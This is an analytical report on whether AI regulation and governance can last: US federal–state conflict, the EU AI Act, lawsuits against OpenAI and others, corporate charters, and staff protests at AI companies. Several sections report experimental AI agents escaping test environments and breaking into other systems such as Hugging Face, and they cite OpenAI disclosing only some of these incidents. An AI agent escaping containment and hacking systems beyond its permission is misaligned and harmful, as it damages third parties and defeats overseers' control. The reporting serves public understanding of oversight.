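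The state laws may be fairly safe until Trump's term ends in January 2029. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027 (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*), so a bill that simply wipes out state laws has little chance. A strict federal law also has little chance, because it would have to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation (Londono, 2026, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute). Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

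The main danger for the states is that Congress will preempt their AI laws through a compromise that both parties want for different reasons, or through a clause in a bill it has to pass. Republican leaders tried to put preemption in the annual defence bill in late 2025 and didn't give up until December.

### What a president can do without Congress

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal statute overrides a conflicting state law. A president who merely opposes a state law can't override it or order state officials to stop enforcing it. Trump could leave the TikTok law unenforced because the Justice Department answers to him, but he has no such authority over California's attorney general, whom the state's voters elect.

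A president can still pressure states in several ways. The December 2025 order used two, according to Broadband Breakfast. It created a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

The task force needs a legal argument that a court will accept. It can argue that a state law conflicts with an existing federal statute, violates free speech by forcing companies to publish information, or burdens trade between states. The trade argument has been weaker since 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork sales that affected farmers nationwide. Withholding grants from states over their AI laws is also open to challenge if Congress never attached that condition to the money.

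Agencies can override state law too, but only where Congress has given them the authority. The FTC voted 2–0 in July 2026 to seek comments on a statement that a law like Colorado's AI Act is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The privacy group EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Since courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, the FTC would have to persuade judges that existing federal law already preempts laws like Colorado's.

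Lawsuits can help weaken a law even without a ruling, however. In 2024, Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI systems in areas such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the law with a milder one based mainly on giving people notice. The lawsuits probably contributed to the change, but legislators had already postponed the law once under pressure from business, so they might have weakened it anyway.

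Presidents have more direct power over AI companies where Congress has already given it to them. CSIS reports that in June 2026 the government used an export control directive to cut off non-US citizens' access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. No state could have imposed that restriction or blocked it by law.

### Is the EU AI Act eroding?

The EU AI Act became law in 2024 and takes effect in stages. Its rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to begin in August 2026, with some following a year later. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the first of these rules were due, and postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

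The EU did not give the same relief to the companies that build the most capable models. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026), the European Commission, the EU's executive body, gained the power on 2 August to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine their developers €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of revenue, 3% of a year's turnover would be about $2 billion. A real fine would be smaller, because the EU counts the previous year's turnover and Anthropic has been growing very fast.

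The Act also covers more than the state laws do. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models begin at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the Commission's AI Office can add smaller models it considers dangerous. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A voluntary Code of Practice describes these duties in more detail. It includes outside evaluation, which a developer can skip if its model resembles one already judged safe or if it can't find qualified experts.

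The Act has kept more of its power over AI development than the headlines about delays suggest. The postponed rules mostly concern how businesses use AI, while the rules on frontier models started on time. The amendment also added a ban on AI "nudification" apps, which began to apply on 2 December.

The delay is still a bad sign for any rule with a distant start date. Companies that have not yet spent money on compliance have good reason to ask for more time, and nobody has benefited from the rule enough to defend it. Illinois's audit could be delayed too.

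The Commission's first big test may be its planned formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, which could open as soon as this month, according to Reuters' account of a 4 December Bloomberg report. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026), some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Act will have survived politically but will not cover some of the most dangerous activity, which happens before a model goes on sale.

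American pressure is the other threat. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American technology companies. The Commission still fined Google €2.95 billion in an advertising case less than two weeks later, so it does not always back down. But an AI investigation would give the US government a new reason to threaten tariffs again, and the Commission can drop an investigation without asking Parliament to change the law.

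### Would developers simply move?

Opponents of these laws often argue that frontier development will go wherever the rules are lightest. NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson warning that a moratorium on AI development would make the United States "lose our edge to China". None of the laws discussed here imposes a moratorium, but strict enough rules could have some of the same effect.

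The usual reply is that developers could not avoid regulation by moving, because the EU's rules and the state laws both depend on where they sell their models. The EU has 450 million people, and California, New York and Illinois together have about a fifth of the American population. Compliance costs are so low that no large developer would give up those markets to avoid writing a safety framework.

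That reply works well against OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which need revenue to pay for compute. It works less well when a company trains a powerful model and uses it only internally, because there is no sale to block. California partly covers this case by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, usually every three months. The reply also works less well against open-weight models from China, because nobody can recall them after release and their developers may have no office or bank account in the regulator's territory.

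New York's original bill would have covered cheap models trained on the outputs of larger ones. The sponsors dropped that provision, which CSIS links to the release of DeepSeek's R1. If small models become as dangerous as today's largest ones, Newsom's objection to SB 1047 will apply to all three state laws. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature has to pass them.

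### Declarations without enforcement

International declarations formally last a long time, mainly because they require little of their signatories. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but the declaration sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

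AI companies have a poor record of keeping earlier promises of this kind. Twenty have signed the May 2024 Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Project Midas, whose tracker CSIS cites, gave Anthropic a B– for keeping them and every other leading developer a C or worse.

Voluntary promises can make a later law easier to pass, because companies can hardly call a requirement impossible after promising to meet it. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments agreed to publish safety frameworks, and California's SB 53 later made publication compulsory. The California legislature wrote in the law that the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily, but that some did not report enough.

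Governments may also use declarations to put off legislation. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants Britain to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI during its 2027 presidency of the G20. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham indicated the compact's principles should come before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had asked for in September. If the G20 talks fail, Britain will have spent a year on them and still have no frontier AI law.

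## Can courts, attorneys general and company charters bind AI developers?

Courts can restrain AI developers even where legislators have passed no AI law, because judges can apply existing rules on fraud, negligence or nuisance to new products. Voters in 43 states elect their attorney general, the state's chief lawyer, separately from the governor, and none of the 50 state attorneys general answers to the president. Company charters are binding under state corporate law, usually Delaware's, so a presidential election doesn't change them.

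Standing is the right to bring a particular case, which usually requires some harm to the person suing. An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused.

Attorneys general from both parties have acted against OpenAI. Florida's Republican attorney general sued the company in June 2026, while a Republican president was trying to get rid of state AI laws. Pennsylvania's, also a Republican, joined a group of states that demanded information about the company's security failures (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

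Congress can still abolish a type of lawsuit. From the late 1990s, dozens of American cities and counties sued gunmakers, often arguing that the companies had created a public nuisance. In 2005 Congress passed a law that blocked most of these suits. Congress could protect AI developers in the same way, though that is unlikely while Democrats control both chambers.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

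In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and sued in November. Four nonprofits had filed a much broader case in the same court four days earlier.

| | California's suit | The nonprofits' suit |
|---|---|---|
| Filed | 16 November 2026 | 12 November 2026 |
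| Defendants | OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies |
| Legal claims | Unfair competition and public nuisance | Unfair competition |
| Remedies sought | Court-ordered changes, civil penalties, restitution, surrender of profits | An order against developing or deploying new models |

California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. Bonta uses these laws to challenge what OpenAI told the public about its safeguards and how it ran its tests. Both laws long predate AI, so they would remain if California repealed SB 53.

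OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these cases, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted messages. OpenAI replied that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The company also objects that Bonta has singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has found.

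The case has barely begun. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so OpenAI's formal answer was not yet due in early December. In a newsletter quoted in The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), Bonta accuses the company of putting "growth and speed ahead of safety", but no judge has ruled on that claim.

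The penalties could be trivial or very large, depending on how the court counts violations. Bonta wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two defendants would owe $400,000 together. But judges can also count every misleading message that reached the public as a violation. In 2020 a California judge counted about 275,000 violations in Johnson & Johnson's marketing of pelvic implants and ordered it to pay $344 million, which an appeals court later cut to $302 million.

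An injunction would probably affect AI development more than a fine would. OpenAI can rewrite its own safety framework, but it would need a court's permission to change an injunction, and a judge could punish it for disobeying. A court could, for example, require stronger barriers between experimental models and the internet, and regular reports to the attorney general.

Nuisance cases can take many years. Californian local governments sued lead paint manufacturers in 2000 and settled in 2019 for $305 million. Courts also disagree about what nuisance law covers. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, ruling that nuisance law did not cover the sale of a legal product. Bonta's case differs because he is challenging OpenAI's own testing as well as what it sells.

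OpenAI has already changed some of its practices, but not because of the lawsuit. Xinhua reports that the company described tighter internet restrictions and more isolated test environments after the July incident. OpenAI's report on the incident came out in August. Attorneys general were already asking questions that month, so the prospect of legal trouble may still have influenced the company.

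### The suit to stop five companies

The nonprofits want a judge to halt frontier development at five companies until further notice, which no legislature in the United States has tried to do. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they rely heavily on the companies' own statements. They quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at about 25%. They also cite Anthropic's warning to investors two days earlier that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

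Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported in September that lawyers were sceptical of this kind of case, before anyone had filed one. The first difficulty is standing. Since 2004, private plaintiffs suing under California's Unfair Competition Law have had to show that they lost money or property, though the attorney general does not have to. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. The US Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in a 2024 case about abortion pills, but California's Supreme Court accepted one in 2023, and its ruling is the one that counts here.

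The remedy is a bigger problem, because an injunction is supposed to fit the violation. A judge who finds that companies tested their agents carelessly would more naturally order better testing than an end to new models. California judges can also decline an unfair competition case that would require them to make complex economic policy. The executives' warnings show that they are worried, but the plaintiffs still have to prove that the companies are breaking the law.

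A complete halt is therefore very unlikely. But if the case gets past the companies' first attempts to have it dismissed, the plaintiffs could demand internal documents and question executives under oath. They might learn more that way than California's transparency law requires the companies to publish.

People who oppose slowing down can also go to court. According to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, AI users in Florida and California have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google for publicly agreeing to slow their development together, which the users call an illegal restraint of competition. American antitrust law triples successful plaintiffs' damages, so even a weak case could make companies hesitate to agree to a joint slowdown.

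### How liability has changed company behaviour

Lawsuits over chatbot harms have changed products quickly, sometimes before any judgment. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI introduced parental controls the next month. California Attorney General Rob Bonta said he was "encouraged" after talking to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and thought the company was making changes urgently, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). OpenAI was also facing terrible publicity and an attorney general's questions, so the suit may not have been the only cause of the changes.

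Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, in 2024 after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her case go ahead and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. That November the company barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots, and in January 2026 it agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families.

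States have since joined in, and Boone reports that at least eight were suing OpenAI over chatbot harms by November 2026. Florida's suit has ten counts and asks for up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Florida Attorney General also wants a court to hold Altman personally liable, which would make it harder for executives to treat damages as a business cost. OpenAI replied to the states that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them.

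Copyright cases have produced much larger payments. Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK* reports that a federal judge approved Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors whose books it had pirated, including about $101.5 million for their lawyers. The authors received roughly $3,000 per book. Anthropic had to destroy the pirated files but did not have to withdraw or retrain any model. The original judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was legal, so a developer can avoid this liability by buying copies and scanning them.

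At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1.5 billion in revenue in about eight days. The settlement did not end its copyright problems. Some authors opted out and are still suing, although Anthropic argues that they waited too long, according to Law360's *Anthropic Says Authors' New AI Copyright Claims Fall Flat*. Law360's *Anthropic Pilfered Elvis Presley Songs To Train AI, Suit Says* reports that the owners of 274 songs recorded by Presley are suing for nearly $50 million.

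Music companies got larger changes to products. When Universal Music settled with the AI song generator Udio in October 2025, Udio stopped letting users download the songs they generated and agreed to build a licensed service. Because Udio needed permission to use Universal's catalogue, Universal had more to bargain with than a victim of an AI accident would have.

Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that in October 2026 a House Democrat published a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers for damages. The draft does not change any company's duties, and President Trump could veto a finished version. If it became law, it could be fairly durable, because injured people and their lawyers would have money at stake in defending it.

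Liability works worst for the largest disasters. Suppose an accident would cause $15 trillion of damage and the responsible company is worth $1.5 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value when it listed. Its owners can lose no more than their shares, so they face about a tenth of the cost and have too little reason to prevent the accident. Insurers normally help by inspecting the risks they cover, but Anthropic's own warning suggests that they may refuse to provide cover. Courts also award most damages after the harm, which is too late if nobody can undo the harm.

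### OpenAI's bargain with two attorneys general

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later created a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control. In December 2024, it proposed ending that control to make raising money easier. State attorneys general make sure that charities use their assets for their stated purpose, so the plan gave the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates, unusual power over OpenAI.

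Campaigners who could not stop OpenAI's restructuring plan themselves appealed to officials with that power. In *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a coalition of nonprofits, foundations and labour leaders asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. A month later, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

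The restructuring took effect in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the company, which is a public benefit corporation, a business that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The attorneys general attached several conditions:

- Directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, and not investors' profits, when they decide safety and security questions.
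- A safety committee of the Foundation can stop the release of a model.
- The company must give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of major changes to its governance.

A Delaware company normally needs its board's approval and a majority vote of its shares to amend its charter. Investors cannot amend OpenAI's charter against the Foundation's wishes, because the Foundation chooses the board. The attorneys general would have to agree to a change in the conditions.

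One weakness of the arrangement is that the Foundation's directors mostly supervise themselves. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, reports the view of the Harvard law professor Jesse Fried that Altman selected the company's current board, and that nearly every Foundation director also sits on it. The safety committee's veto also did not prevent the July 2026 incident, which happened during testing. Bonta has now sued both the Foundation and the company, a year after he let the restructuring go ahead.

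Elon Musk, who had helped found and fund OpenAI and also owned a competitor, xAI, sued to stop the restructuring. He argued that OpenAI's leaders had broken their promise to run it as a charity. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to block the conversion while the case continued, and on 18 May 2026 a jury ruled against him. The trial still produced useful public testimony from former board members, who said Altman had misled them. Musk's defeat leaves the two attorneys general best placed to enforce OpenAI's charitable mission. Both are elected, so a successor could enforce the conditions more strictly or agree to relax them.

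### Who can overrule Anthropic's trust?

Anthropic has always been a for-profit company, so it could design its own safeguard. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees with no financial interest in the company, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. They hold a special class of stock that lets them elect and remove a majority of the board.

The trust's original design let stockholders override it. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that a supermajority could amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent, and that the required share would grow as the technology became more powerful. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objects that Anthropic had not published the details, so outsiders could not tell whether the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

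The details were still hard to check three years later. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, read the company's charter in October, shortly before its stock-market listing, and found nothing in it that let stockholders overrule the trust. Converting the trust's stock into ordinary shares required the trustees' consent. Any override therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

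Fried thinks the override makes Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's. In a paper with Idan Reiter, he starts with Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it accepted independent directors with power to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors decided to end sales through the company's Israeli licensee. Unilever lost billions in market value and then gave the licensee permanent rights to the brand, the opposite of what the directors wanted. Fried sees the same pattern in OpenAI's 2023 board crisis, after which the directors most concerned about safety lost their seats. He argues that trustees who know investors can remove them will not push as far as those directors did.

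Trustees who back down whenever investors strongly object may keep the trust in existence and influence minor decisions, but they would probably fail to stop an important and profitable model. There is little evidence so far, because only three companies have tried such guardians.

### What a stock-market listing changes

Going public brings in thousands of outside investors who may care only about returns. Anthropic's founders prepared for this by giving themselves extra votes, which The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* describes as protection from outside shareholder pressure. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including electing the directors the trust does not choose. Other employees get a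 separate class of stock, which Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) describes as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the board | Who can change or overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI since October 2025 | The Foundation chooses all directors | The board and a majority of shares can amend the charter; the attorneys general must agree to change their conditions |
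| Anthropic's trust as designed in 2023 | The trust chooses a majority once fully in effect | A supermajority of stockholders, which rises over time |
| Anthropic after listing | The trust chooses a majority; the founders' share decides the other seats | The founders and employees, voting together |

The last entry is based on Mowshowitz (2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* adds that the trust will effectively run the company once enough founders have left. Fried commented in June, before the founders' share existed. Outside investors now hold less than half of the general votes, so they can't outvote the founders on matters decided by those votes. The founders have become harder to challenge, whether the challenger wants faster growth or more caution.

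Listing also creates new opportunities to sue. Stockholders can bring a derivative suit, in which they sue directors on the company's behalf. Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement* describes one over the data used to train Apple's AI. In a private public benefit corporation, only investors with at least 2% of the shares can sue directors for neglecting its public purpose. Once the company lists, $2 million of stock is enough. At Anthropic's listing price, 2% would have cost about $30 billion, whereas a safety group with a few wealthy supporters can afford $2 million. The group would still have trouble winning, because Delaware law protects directors who make an informed decision without a conflict of interest, unless no sensible person would have approved that decision.

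OpenAI's arrangement faces a different risk if the company goes public. Fried expects that OpenAI may ask the attorneys general to loosen the conditions if investors offer too little for its shares because of the Foundation's powers.

Delaware can also change the law these charters depend on, and companies can pressure it by threatening to leave. Musk moved Tesla's legal home to Texas in 2024 after a Delaware judge struck down his pay package, and other companies considered following. In March 2025 Delaware made it harder for stockholders to challenge deals that benefit a company's controlling owner.

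## When can technical staff change what an AI company does?

Researchers can put pressure on companies by threatening to leave, just as companies can put pressure on Delaware. In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organisation gets worse, its members can leave, which he called "exit", or stay and try to change it, which he called "voice". A resignation is exit, while a petition, a strike or a complaint to a manager is voice.

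Departures can weaken dissent within an organization. Hirschman gave the example of a declining public school. The parents who care most about quality move their children to private schools, so the school loses the people most likely to complain. Similarly, if an AI company's most worried researchers resign, fewer of the remaining staff will object to the next risky decision. But managers also have more reason to listen to people who could leave. Occasionally departures even encourage dissent, as in East Germany in 1989, when so many people left for the West that others took to the streets to demand change.

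### What gives staff bargaining power

Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, used research on unions to explain why AI researchers had won several disputes with their employers. In that research, workers have bargaining power if they can make disagreement expensive for the employer and can bear their own share of the cost. Belfield's analysis and later disputes point to four conditions for staff power:

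- The company can't easily replace their skills.
- They can act together.
- They could work for a credible alternative employer.
- Management can afford what they ask for.

In 2020 AI researchers were hard to replace. Belfield cites salaries of $300,000 to $500,000 for specialists with little or no industry experience. Researchers also knew one another from a few conferences, which made organising easier. Their main weaknesses were that few belonged to unions and many had signed non-disclosure agreements, which can silence people even after they leave. Belfield expected their power to depend on whether demand for researchers kept up with supply and whether a much larger field would still share the same values.

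### Five disputes compared

The percentages below are rough, and they use the whole company's headcount. They therefore understate support among the people who actually build AI models.

| Dispute | Who took part | Share of staff | Demand | Result | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Project Maven, 2018 | About 4,000 signed | 5% | End a Pentagon contract and stay out of warfare | Google let the contract expire and pledged not to build AI weapons | Pledge dropped in February 2025 |
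| OpenAI, November 2023 | More than 700 signed | 95% | Bring back Sam Altman and replace the board | Altman returned within five days | Altman still led the company in 2026 |
| Google, Project Nimbus, 2024 | Dozens joined sit-ins | Under 0.1% | End a cloud contract with Israel | Google dismissed about 50 people | No concession |
| Microsoft, 2025 | About 1,500 signed | 0.7% | End contracts with Israel's military | Microsoft dismissed several protesters, then cut some services to one military unit | No known reversal, but most contracts continued |
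| Google, classified work, April 2026 | More than 600 signed | 0.3% | Refuse classified Pentagon work | Google signed the contract | No concession |

### What happened after the Maven victory

Project Maven used AI to pick out objects in video from military drones. Google's part in it became public in March 2018, and at least 12 employees resigned over it, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. In June Google announced it would not renew the contract. It also published AI principles that ruled out weapons and any surveillance that breaks international norms. That October it withdrew from bidding for a much larger Pentagon cloud contract.

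Google could easily afford to give in. The contract was worth a few million dollars, although leaked emails showed that executives hoped it would grow to $250 million a year. Google also depends on the public using its products, and Belfield thinks this makes it more sensitive to bad publicity than a company with a few large clients, such as the data company Palantir.

Palantir then took over the Maven work, and the Pentagon has since made Maven a core military system with funding for several years. Google's staff changed what their company built, but they did not stop the military from getting the technology. A town faces the same problem when it blocks a data centre and the developer builds somewhere else.

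The weapons pledge lasted six years and eight months, much longer than Biden's executive order on AI. But Google had started to rebuild its military business well before it dropped the pledge. In December 2022 it won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract, which its AI principles allowed. In February 2025 it deleted the passage on weapons and surveillance from those principles. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, the company's main AI lab, co-wrote a blog post that justified the change by citing global competition over AI.

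Google could drop the pledge without anyone's consent, so the pledge's strength depended on the staff's ability to protest again, which had weakened. Google's parent company grew from about 85,000 employees in early 2018 to more than 180,000 by the end of 2024. Even if nobody had left, fewer than half of the staff in 2025 could have been there for the Maven protest. Belfield had warned that newcomers might not share the earlier researchers' commitment. Staff had also seen the company dismiss people for protesting.

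### Why the 2026 letter failed

On 27 April 2026, Google employees wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to refuse classified work for the Pentagon. More than 20 directors and vice presidents signed the letter, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). The employees argued that Google can't see how the military uses its models on networks cut off from the internet. They also warned that AI systems "can centralize power" and "do make mistakes", according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026).

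Google announced the contract within three days of receiving the letter. *Google DeepMind workers vote to unionise* (Stan, 2026) reports that the terms permit "any lawful purpose". They also state that the military should not use the models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who resigned from DeepMind in October, told the BBC that Google does not seem to have the power to veto what the Pentagon does.

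The signatories of the 2026 letter were senior and their argument was technically sound, but Google had much more to lose by giving in than it did in 2018. The Next Web puts the market for classified AI in the tens of billions of dollars, and the government had just shown, in its dispute with Anthropic, that it would punish a company for refusing its terms. The low number of signatures also weakened the letter, which attracted less than a sixth as many as the Maven petition from a workforce more than twice as large. A third of the signatories asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation.

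Large numbers of staff still sign petitions about their own jobs. In July 2026 more than 4,500 Google employees called for better protection against layoffs, including a chance to leave voluntarily before the company dismisses anyone, according to TechNews' *Google 員工總部集會抗議，4,500 人連署要皮查伊給就業保障* (2026). Employees who fear layoffs are less likely to risk their jobs by protesting a military contract.

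### Do resignations work better than letters?

Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher, tried nearly every way to influence the company from inside before he left. He organised a petition to Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, that more than 250 DeepMind employees signed. He also drafted rules for overseeing government contracts and wrote directly to Hassabis. Turner writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that Google never evaluated his proposal before signing the deal. *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reports that a Google director had left over the military contracts a month before Turner published his account.

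The engineer Sofia Liguori, who had joined DeepMind to work on electricity grids, resigned in October. She objected to Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries. She told Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, how she came to see her employer as dangerously powerful.

None of these resignations ended a military contract. A researcher who leaves Google over military work also has few similar employers to choose from. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that eight companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX (which owns xAI), made agreements with the Pentagon on AI for classified networks. If all the large employers do the work a researcher objects to, a threat to join a competitor is not very convincing.

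Liguori did win something smaller by publishing DeepMind's employment contract, which bars researchers from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), a newsletter article sympathetic to unions, reports that DeepMind now wants to change that clause, even for people who have already signed it. Google would give up almost nothing by changing the clause, while keeping it was producing bad headlines. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) describes growing frustration among DeepMind's London staff with the restrictions.

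Resignations have a more lasting effect when the people who leave start a new organization. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021, partly because they disagreed with how it handled safety. They created a competitor with different policies, which gave other worried researchers somewhere to go. Jan Leike resigned as co-leader of OpenAI's long-term safety team in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic within weeks, and OpenAI closed his former team.

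### Nimbus and Microsoft

Project Nimbus is a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon have provided cloud services to Israel's government since 2021. In April 2024 staff protesting the contract occupied Google offices in New York and California, including the office of the head of its cloud business. Police arrested nine people, and Google dismissed about 50, some of whom said they had not taken part.

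The Nimbus protesters met almost none of the four conditions. Few people took part, the contract was valuable, and many of the protesters had skills Google could replace. They also occupied offices, which let Google present the dismissals as punishment for disruption. American labour law protects workers who act together over pay and working conditions, but gives much weaker protection to those who object to a customer.

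Microsoft also dismissed protesters in 2025, including two engineers who interrupted its 50th anniversary event, but later made a concession. In August the Guardian and two Israeli news outlets reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft investigated and in September cut off some storage and AI services to the unit.

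The press probably deserves more credit than the staff. Microsoft had resisted the protesters for more than a year but acted seven weeks after the Guardian's story appeared, and its president, Brad Smith, thanked the newspaper for its reporting. Still, the protests had already made the contracts a sensitive subject inside the company. Microsoft also conceded much less than the protesters wanted. The unit reportedly planned to move its data to Amazon, much as Palantir took over Google's work on Maven.

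### OpenAI's staff against its board

The most successful staff revolt in the AI industry returned Sam Altman to his job as chief executive of OpenAI. The company's nonprofit board dismissed him on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had the legal authority to dismiss him, and its duty was to OpenAI's mission rather than to investors. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. Altman was back by 22 November, and three of the four directors who had removed him soon left the board.

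OpenAI's staff met all four conditions. The company could not have replaced 95% of its staff, and they organised over a single weekend. Microsoft, which already had the right to use OpenAI's technology, had publicly offered to hire all of them. The company also lost nothing by meeting their demand, since its managers and investors wanted the same thing and only the directors had to give something up.

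The staff also had financial reasons to want Altman back. OpenAI was about to let employees sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk. Employees may also have thought the board was wrong, especially because it gave so little explanation. The case shows that staff power does not automatically favour caution. It also shows that directors whose charter lets them dismiss a chief executive still depend on staff being willing to keep working for them.

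### A union at DeepMind

A petition has no force once people stop signing, so some DeepMind staff in London want a union. In May 2026, 98% of those who voted supported the idea, but Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* reports that only members of the Communication Workers Union voted. Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) says that Google refused to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through a public mediation body.

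The talks did not satisfy the staff. On 12 November two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a British government body, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Google would have to respect the result of a ballot. About 1,000 people would qualify for representation, or 1,200 by Steinhorn's count. Stan's *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (2026) reports that recruitment has also become easier, because a new law gives British unions a right to enter workplaces and Google has let the union Prospect recruit in its offices.

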